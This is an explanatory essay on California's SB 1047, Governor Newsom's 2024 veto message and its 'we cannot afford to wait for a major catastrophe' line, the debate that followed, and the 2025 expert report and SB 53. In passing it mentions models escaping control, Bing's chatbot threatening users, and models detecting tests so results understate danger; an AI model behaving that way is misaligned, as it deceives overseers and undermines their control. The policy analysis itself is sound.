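# "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe": Newsom's line in the SB 1047 veto

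## What the bill required and what the veto message says

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies developing the most expensive AI models, to prevent disasters such as a biological weapons attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message to the legislature, Newsom (2024) nevertheless agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting to protect the public.

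The sentence opens the eighth of the letter's eleven paragraphs, after Newsom's main objections to the bill. Some readers thought it contradicted the veto, while others thought it showed that Newsom agreed with the bill's aim but not its design. Judging between these readings requires knowing what the bill would have done and what the letter says just before and after the sentence. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Wiener.

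### The bill

SB 1047 dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* described systems above the compute threshold as "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today".

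The bill also covered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. The original developer's duties covered copies of its model, including copies combined with other software.

The bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent was "critical harm". A model had to cause or "materially enable" one of these:

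- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model makes the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
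- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the bill required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to training and to every copy of the model under the developer's control. The press called this shutdown requirement a "kill switch". It did not cover copies outside the developer's control, such as those downloaded by others after a public release.

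The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before release, it had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

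The bill required that, each year after release, a senior officer sign a statement of compliance and an outside auditor check the company. The company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds), a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to. An event counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

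The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Because an imminent threat was enough, the state could have sought these penalties before any harm occurred. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the rules or that a model, even one below the threshold, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

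Under the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency would have written regulations, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved them. The governor would have appointed five of the board's members. The bill also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature paid for it.

The bill's duties would have begun in stages. Most have no separate start date, so they would have taken effect with the law.

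| Date | What would have begun |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2025 (California's usual date for a law signed the previous September) | Duties before training and before release, statements of compliance, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| January 1, 2026 | Yearly outside audits, penalties for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, the Board of Frontier Models |
| By January 1, 2027, then every year | State regulations updating the compute thresholds and governing audits, state guidance on preventing critical harm |

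Reports of the final Assembly vote conflict. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 ayes and 16 noes on August 28. On the same day, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave the result as 49–15, and Legal Insurrection's *Controversial Artificial Intelligence Safety Bill Passes California Legislature* gave 41–9. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat chamber, so that count probably dates from before the roll closed. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reproduces the bill's history, which shows that the Senate voted 32–1 for the bill on May 21 and 30–9 to accept the Assembly's changes on August 29. Opposition had grown even though Wiener had softened the bill between the two Senate votes. Fortune (2024) reported in August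 that his amendments that month replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped a proposed new state regulator.

### The veto message

Newsom begins by summarizing the bill. He describes the Board of Frontier Models as a body that would oversee the development of large models, a broader role than in the final text, where its main task was to approve the agency's rules. He then writes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he takes the responsibility to regulate them seriously. He praises the legislature for other bills that year on "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, threats to online privacy and disruption of the workforce.

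In the fifth paragraph, Newsom presents the dispute as a choice between regulating systems above a certain cost and number of computations and evaluating their "actual risks" regardless of both. The contrast is less sharp in the bill's text. Under SB 1047, developers had to test models above the compute threshold, but whether they could release them depended on the risk that remained after testing and safeguards.

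Newsom first argues that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models may turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also put this objection first among his reasons. He is right about the coverage. The agency could have changed the number of operations each year, but the $100 million cost floor was in the statute, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside however the agency set the number. In his sentence about smaller models, Newsom also warns of curtailing innovation. The two objections are in tension, since a law that also covered small models would have burdened more developers.

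Newsom's second objection is that the bill ignores whether a system is deployed in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Instead, he writes, it applies strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them. This is an argument for use-based regulation, which depends on what an AI system is used for, regardless of its size. SB 1047's duties did apply whatever a covered model was used for, but they fell on the developer. Wiener's office had said in February that business customers would have no new obligations. A shop using a covered model to answer e-mails would have had nothing to file. Fortune (2024), reporting the veto, wrote that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus "only" on AI in high-risk settings. In the letter, he criticizes the bill for ignoring the setting but does not ask that the setting be the only test.

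Newsom then writes, "Let me be clear - I agree with the author", and says that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He adds that California "will not abandon its responsibility". Safety protocols "must be adopted", he writes, proactive guardrails should be put in place, and bad actors should face severe consequences that are clear and enforceable. He does not say who must adopt the protocols or by when.

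In the same paragraph, Newsom says he does not agree that keeping the public safe means settling for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He does not define the phrase, but it most likely means evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing, which lawmakers could use to decide what to regulate and when. He ends the paragraph by asking that any framework keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 had two provisions for this, neither of which Newsom mentions: its compute thresholds would be updated yearly, and each developer had to review its own protocol every year.

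In the ninth paragraph Newsom rejects two views held by other opponents of the bill: that there is "no problem here to solve", and that California has no role where AI touches national security. He writes that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does not act, so long as it rests on "empirical evidence and science". This is a considerable concession in a veto, because he gives up the argument that AI safety is a matter for the federal government alone.

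He then gives examples of evidence-based work. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's audit rules to be at least consistent with it. California's own agencies were analyzing AI threats to critical infrastructure under an executive order he had issued in September 2023. He also cites over a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks".

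Newsom writes of "demonstrable" risks, "known" risks and "actual threats", but the disasters in SB 1047 were mostly ones that no AI model had yet caused, so evidence about them would have to come from tests, near misses and trends in what models can do. He doesn't say how much of that evidence the state would need before acting, so readers can't tell from the letter when the wait he rejects would become too long. He ends by promising to work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academia on a path forward, "including legislation and regulation", and then declines to sign the bill.

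### What Newsom was agreeing with

Wiener had argued from the start that lawmakers should act before harm occurred. In the February press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, he spoke of "hard lessons learned over the last decade" from the unchecked growth of new technology, and the office warned that California's government "cannot afford to be complacent". In an interview with NPR (2024), he gave social media as an example of how people "ignore risk until something terrible happens", and asked, "Why don't we get ahead of the risk for once?" He told the news site TechCrunch, in a remark that Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeats, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." When the Assembly passed the bill, he praised the Assembly for "working proactively".

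None of these remarks contains Newsom's exact words, though "cannot afford" appears in both the February release and the veto message. The remarks share the premise that the state should act before a disaster happens. Wiener concluded from it that developers of the largest models should have legal duties now. Newsom accepted the premise but vetoed the bill that was based on it.

Wiener and Newsom were also close on the role of the state. Wiener told Fortune in August that California had repeatedly stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction", and Newsom's ninth paragraph allows for the state to do so. They were further apart on the evidence. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the harms in the bill were ones "that people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that the question was whether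 AI would make them easier. He thought the danger was already clear enough to justify legislation. After the veto, a statement from his office still called for safeguards "before a catastrophe occurs".

### How news reports shortened the sentence

Few reports quoted the whole paragraph, and the cuts changed its meaning. Digital Trends starts its quotation at "We cannot afford to wait" and continues with California's responsibility. Without "I agree with the author", the line reads as Newsom's own pledge, and readers cannot tell that he is conceding a point to the bill's author.

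West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) keeps Newsom's agreement but broadens it from the bill's author to "proponents of the bill". It also joins the line to words from the next paragraph, so that Newsom appears to require "empirical evidence and science" for any regulation. In the letter, that condition applies to a California-only approach. The joined quotation omits the commitments to protocols and guardrails and the words "I do not agree, however". Courthouse News paraphrases the line, saying Newsom agrees with Wiener that the state can't wait for a "major incident". This correctly identifies whom Newsom agrees with, but it replaces "catastrophe" with "incident", which can mean something much less serious.

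Readers need both halves of the paragraph to understand Newsom's position. Someone who saw only the agreement and the commitments could think he had signed the bill, and someone who saw only the demand for a trajectory analysis could conclude that he wanted to wait. Engadget quotes the "I agree with the author" sentence in full and continues into what follows. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a Substack post by thezvi, reprints the whole paragraph before arguing with it.

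## Whether the line contradicts the veto: the argument of autumn 2024

Taken literally, the line does not contradict the veto. A governor can believe that the state must act before a catastrophe and still think a particular bill is a bad way to do it. He should then explain why, and Newsom's reasons persuaded few of the bill's supporters. Most of their criticism in the following days was about those reasons, and only a few people discussed the line itself.

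### Who commented on the sentence

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to calling it a contradiction. He wrote that SB 1047 would mainly have made developers who spend $100 million on a model "create, publish and abide by some chosen set of safety protocols". Since Newsom had just written that safety protocols must be adopted, Mowshowitz found it "hard to reconcile this statement with thinking SB 1047 is bad". This complaint is harder to answer because it is more about protocols than about waiting. Newsom could say he had another plan for acting early, but he could hardly say the bill lacked protocols. Mowshowitz still took the paragraph as a sign that Newsom "clearly wants" California to act ahead of harm, though by an approach Mowshowitz thought would not work.

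Two writers who had argued against the bill also quoted the line. Dean Ball, a policy writer, called the veto wise in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and wrote that Newsom clearly intended to regulate AI further. He left the demand for a trajectory analysis out of his quotation and ended it just before "but it must be based on empirical evidence", so Newsom's commitment looks firmer than it does in the letter. Rohit Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next*, concluded from the line that Newsom "doesn't worry about premature regulation" but worries about rules that target general capabilities instead of uses.

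Wiener accused Newsom of inconsistency, though he did not quote the sentence. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he summarized Newsom's position in the letter as being that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the risks are urgent "but we must move with caution". He called the veto a missed opportunity for California to lead, but said he was glad that Newsom agreed the risks were real. He looked forward to working with the governor's experts while there was still time to act before a catastrophe.

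Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was friendlier. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, he described the final bill as imperfect but "a promising first step". He saw its core as the idea that developers should write meaningful safety policies for their most powerful systems and that someone should be able to check whether they follow them. He said many people would have to work together on the right rules, and welcomed the news that Newsom "shares this view". The statement falls well short of endorsing the veto, and Mowshowitz thought Clark was being diplomatic.

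Three weeks before Newsom did so, the state's main business lobby had also praised the bill's aim while opposing the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), dated September 6, agreed that efforts to promote AI safety "are critical" but said that SB 1047 had "missed the mark entirely". After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and repeated the point more mildly. An opponent can easily praise a bill's aim, so the form of Newsom's sentence is weak evidence of how much he meant it.

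The angriest responses concerned his sentence about small models. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed that Newsom had really vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough, and Michael Cohen, another critic, who pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill needed to go further. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, wrote that the constituency for rejecting the bill on this ground "is zero". All three disbelieved this reason for the veto, but even if they were right, Newsom could still have meant what he wrote about catastrophe.

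### Whether acting early required signing this bill

To get from "we cannot wait for a catastrophe" to "Newsom should have signed SB 1047", a critic needs three further premises:

1. The bill would have lowered the risk of a catastrophe.
2. Its costs were acceptable.
3. Nothing better would come soon enough.

Newsom disputes all three in the letter, but he does not argue any of them fully.

Newsom answers the first by saying the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He does not deny that testing the largest models would make them safer. For the bill to leave the public no safer overall, people would have to relax about small models because the state was watching the large ones, and this would have to do more harm than the tests did good. He gives no evidence for either step. His claim that small models "may emerge" as equally dangerous is also a forecast, and two paragraphs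 later he faults the bill for lacking an empirical basis.

The letter gives even less detail about costs. Newsom mentions the "potential expense" of curtailing innovation and closes with a worry about thwarting the technology's promise, but he gives no estimate and does not say which duty would be too expensive. Other opponents identified the provisions they objected to. Ball argued that the bill tried to do too much at once by combining liability for developers, an auditing industry with its own regulator, a public computing cluster, and a little-debated rule requiring data centers to check who their customers are. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the same customer checks and to "untenable liability risks".

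Supporters replied that the large companies had already accepted the bill's main duties. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised the White House and other governments that they would test for dangerous capabilities, and that SB 1047 would have made those promises binding. Two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) warned Newsom that opponents had misdescribed which developers the bill covered and how far its shutdown requirement reached.

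Mowshowitz looked at share prices to see whether investors expected SB 1047 to damage the AI industry. On September 17, after Newsom criticized the bill in public, its odds of becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on Polymarket, a betting site. If investors had expected damage, shares of companies such as Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta should have risen. Mowshowitz found no substantial move that day, and none when markets opened after the veto. This is decent evidence against large costs for large companies. It is much weaker evidence about startups and developers of open models (which anyone can download and modify), the groups Newsom said he was worried about.

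The third premise most needed an argument, because Newsom was asking the state to wait, if only for a better bill. In the letter he promises to work toward "legislation and regulation" but gives no date. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which the Office of the Governor of California published the same day, is more specific. In it, Newsom said he would work "thoughtfully — and swiftly" toward a solution. He named three people to help lead the work: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. He also promised to continue working with the legislature in its next session.

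A law passed in that session would normally take effect in January 2026, a year after most of SB 1047's duties would have begun. Whether that was soon enough depended on how likely a disaster was in the meantime and whether a second bill would come. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said in the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a gamble. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SB 1047 gets vetoed* feared that there "might not be another try", since rejected bills often disappear unless a powerful interest keeps bringing them back. AEI's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) was more hopeful that the veto could lead to more pragmatic safety policy. Newsom did not address the likelihood of a disaster or of a second bill.

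A better bill in 2025 would not have justified the veto on its own, because Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and improved it later. Cohen suggested roughly this approach, starting with rules for the biggest models and then extending them. Krishnan disagreed, arguing that legislators should not pass a bill just because it is minimally restrictive if they are still unclear about its benefits and many people see real flaws in it. His reply works if there is serious doubt that the bill would have reduced the risk at modest cost. If it probably would have, signing and amending it was the better course.

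### What Newsom meant by evidence

The charge of contradiction is strongest where Newsom asks for evidence. If he meant evidence of harm that AI has already done, the demand conflicts with the line, since nobody could show that a catastrophe is possible until one had happened. If he would also accept measurements of what models can do and how fast they are improving, there is no conflict.

The letter's wording supports two readings. "Known" risks and "actual threats" suggest harm already seen, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, took him to want more laws like those on deepfakes. But a "trajectory" extends into the future, and a capability is something a model could do, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This second reading, which includes possible future harm, fits his actions that day better. According to the Office of the Governor of California,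 he asked his experts to analyze frontier models' capabilities "and attendant risks". He also signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. He was clearly willing to have the state study disasters that AI had not yet caused, but whether he would regulate based on such a study was still unknown.

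Some opponents of the bill set a stricter standard. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who thought it unwise to regulate large models "to address hypotheticals". Krishnan would allow early rules only if we knew roughly what will happen as models get bigger, with about the rigor of climate research, and also thought that developers were hiding dangerous abilities or flaws. His test permits action before a disaster in principle, but few new technologies would meet the first condition in time. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

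The wider meaning clears Newsom of contradiction, but it also weakens his case against this bill, because the bill would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the general argument by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. The paper argues that limited knowledge of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because regulators and the public use them to find out what is in the food.

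They also doubt that the evidence will arrive without rules, so a government that waits for developers to volunteer it may wait a long time, even if the danger is real. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms against writing dangers down, since a plaintiff may later obtain the documents. A record of success can also mislead. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

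Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules, including risk assessments by developers and by outsiders, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documented shutdown procedures. SB 1047 contained versions of most of these, but it went further. It required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas Casper and colleagues would have them document any procedures they have, and it forbade release when an unreasonable risk remained. The ban on release is substantive by their definitions, so Newsom could accept their argument and still say that California did not yet know enough to impose it. It would be much harder for him to reject the testing and reporting duties for the same reason. In the letter he rejects the whole bill without making this distinction.

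Casper and colleagues treat Newsom himself less carefully. They present him as opposing a bill for addressing risks nobody had yet observed, and they quote him as saying that "[Our] approach" must rest on empirical evidence. In the letter, that requirement applies to "a California-only approach", and they leave out the line about not waiting for a catastrophe. They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns for delay. That history shows that an industry can misuse such calls, but not that Newsom did, and they themselves caution readers against judging the people they cite from quotations out of context.

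### Regulating models or regulating uses

Others shared Newsom's view that rules should depend on how people use AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigned against SB 1047, wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill made "a fundamental mistake" by regulating technology instead of applications. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) that regulation should focus on systems, not models. The idea is appealing because the same model can draft a birthday card or help run a power station, and only the second use seems to need a regulator.

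A rule for users works only if the person using the model obeys it. Alexander compared two cases. If OpenAI trains a model and a legal services firm adapts it for paralegal work, the state can reasonably hold the firm responsible for safety. If Meta releases a model and al-Qaeda adapts it for terrorism, the rule would apply to al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply with California law. Mowshowitz added that people can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose, and that once a developer has published the weights, nobody can control how people use the model. In his view, only the developer could prevent the worst outcomes.

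These replies are strong for the disasters SB 1047 was written to prevent, most of which involve criminals or a model acting outside human control. They are weaker when the operator is a lawful business. A state can inspect a utility that lets an AI system manage part of the electric grid, for example, but the bill's duties would not have applied to it. Newsom had found a real gap, but a second law could have filled it alongside SB 1047.

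Use-based rules might also have burdened businesses more than the bill Newsom vetoed. Ball, who supported the veto, devoted much of his post to warning against them. He wrote that American policymakers define "high stakes" so broadly that it can cover almost anything valuable, and that "critical infrastructure" already includes casinos and ballparks. Businesses, he warned, could end up filing paperwork each time they tried something new with a computer. An executive order of Newsom's already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz also predicted this kind of burden and thought the likely result was something like the European Union's AI Act. He and Ball disagreed about the veto but agreed that Newsom's apparent alternative was worse for the small companies Newsom hoped to protect.

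The objection about small models has a better basis than its critics allowed. Ashwinee Panda, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, expected dangerous abilities to appear in small models as more people copied the big laboratories' use of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computing power can be poor proxies for risk. They still defend thresholds based on them, because governments may have no workable alternative until they can evaluate AI systems well themselves, and because a mistake under a process rule usually results in some unnecessary paperwork.

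It is harder to see why the gap called for a veto, since legislators can add to a law that covers too little. Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, an article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, asked whether the risk from both large and small models meant that "we shouldn't regulate either". Newsom's best answer would have been that size is the wrong measure, so lowering the threshold would catch thousands of harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones. That would be an argument for a different design. He hints at this argument when he asks for an assessment of "actual risks" regardless of size, but he does not say who would assess the risks of every small model or how.

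Even Newsom's allies seem to have missed his point. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked him for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big tech. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noticed that Newsom had just criticized the bill for exempting small models, which were meant as a proxy for small companies. Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's objections while there was still time to change the bill.

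### Newsom's motives

Whether Newsom believed his reasons is a separate question from whether they were good. He could have written a consistent letter even if he vetoed the bill to please donors, and he could have argued badly in good faith.

The best evidence of Newsom's thinking is what he said on September 17, twelve days before the veto, at the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he feared the bill would discourage AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, adding that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. The law firm Covington & Burling gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which he worried about the chilling effect "particularly in the open source community". He also said, "I can't solve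 for everything", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024).

Mowshowitz thought these remarks revealed Newsom's real motive. Newsom had worried that SB 1047 would hurt small developers, and now he was rejecting it because it left them out. The two positions are not quite incompatible. Small developers often build on large open models, so a rule that made Meta hesitate to release one could hurt them even though the bill exempted their own work. But in September, Newsom talked mostly about the harm to California's AI industry, which was probably his main reason for the veto. The letter gives that concern only a few words, and its lead objection is that the bill covers too little.

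Lobbying over SB 1047 was heavy. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall, including the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the public campaign against SB 1047, had hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the bill's failure showed the power of the "deep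 pocketed tech industry".

Newsom's choice of advisers added to the suspicion. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Li had opposed the bill in an op-ed. Her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Casper and colleagues later criticized Li and four co-authors for not disclosing their ties to AI companies in an article calling for evidence-based AI policy.

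The bill's opponents had access to Newsom and money at stake, but that does not establish that they changed his mind. Supporters also pressed him, including Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred Hollywood figures. Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording Ball had helped to make neutral. Newsom had defied technology companies before, and that year he signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for minors over their trade groups' objections. But the Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that the outcome of a bill like this depends on "who the last person on the call was".

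The critics who most doubted Newsom disagreed about what he would do next. Alexander wrote that Newsom "obviously has no plan" for a stricter bill, and compared his new expert committee to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer. Mowshowitz was just as scornful of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto, but expected him to sign further AI bills with more impact than those of 2024, and feared they would be the wrong ones.

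## What followed in 2025: the expert report and SB 53

Alexander was right that Newsom had no stricter bill in mind, but the expert committee Alexander mocked did publish a report, on June 17, 2025. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have and applies above the same compute threshold.

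### The report Newsom commissioned

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office announced that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes would help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting from a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The veto message uses almost the same phrase without defining it, so their report is the best guide to what Newsom was asking for in practice.

The three experts led the project, and researchers from their institutions did much of the writing. They circulated a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any particular bill, but they argue for using many kinds of evidence. They note that evidence-based policy in medicine often favors randomized trials. They consider the science of testing AI too immature for that standard, so they also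 count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. As an example, they write that people can predict the extensive harm a nuclear weapon would cause without watching one explode.

The bomb example is more clear-cut than AI, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this. They list scams, bias and privacy violations as risks with established evidence of harm, but describe the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing". Some experts think the risks in the second group are decades away, while others expect harm to society within months. Experts also disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and the report finds partial evidence for all three. Newsom signed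 SB 53 without expert agreement on how quickly AI would advance.

The report gives specific examples of what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and the company wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These examples are evidence about capabilities, which Newsom had asked for, though not evidence of a disaster. Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, so the results may understate the danger.

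Bommasani and colleagues give reasons for acting before harm occurs, which the veto message did not. They point to computer security, where researchers warned in the 1970s that systems were insecure. In 1988 a graduate student's worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, reached 5 to 10 percent of all internet-connected computers within a day. Policymakers kept responding to single incidents, and the insecure design became too entrenched to replace. The report concludes that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", and that failing to act on AI would be extremely harmful if the most worried experts are right. Seat belts took almost a decade to go from Volvo's first modern design to a federal mandate, and the report warns that society has only "a fraction of the time" for AI.

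These histories show that waiting can do harm, but not how often it does, because the early warnings proved correct in each of the cautionary cases. A fair test would include early rules against dangers that never materialized. Some commenters on the draft made a related complaint, that it had too few examples of failed policy.

The report mostly responds to uncertainty by seeking more information. It recommends published safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, much like the process rules Casper and colleagues had proposed. Its motto is "trust but verify", and it treats verification as essential because transparency alone is "insufficient" when companies can distort what the public understands.

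The report partly supports Newsom on compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues write that measures of cost, such as training compute, "should not be used alone". Training compute is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model, algorithms keep getting more efficient, and developers now use more of their computing power to run models after training. But developers can measure training compute, and can estimate it before training starts. The report therefore suggests that compute may work best as an easy first filter to find the developers who deserve a closer look. SB 1047's ban on risky releases had used compute in roughly this way.

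### What SB 53 requires

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have encouraged Wiener to put its findings into his bill, which he did in July 2025. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

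A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights. The framework must also cover models the developer uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company could comply with a fairly thin framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis for lawmakers, calls the approach "very light-touch". But a company must follow the framework it publishes, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

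When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

The assessments concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of three things:

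- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers "foreseeable" risks, so developers must assess disasters that no model has yet caused. By signing it, Newsom accepted that the state may regulate before such harm occurs, a question his veto message had left open.

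SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" is narrower than SB 1047's definition of "critical harm". It doubles the damage threshold, drops the catch-all for other grave harms, and counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker brought down the electric grid by following a model's precise instructions, the attack would have met SB 1047's definition but probably wouldn't meet SB 53's.

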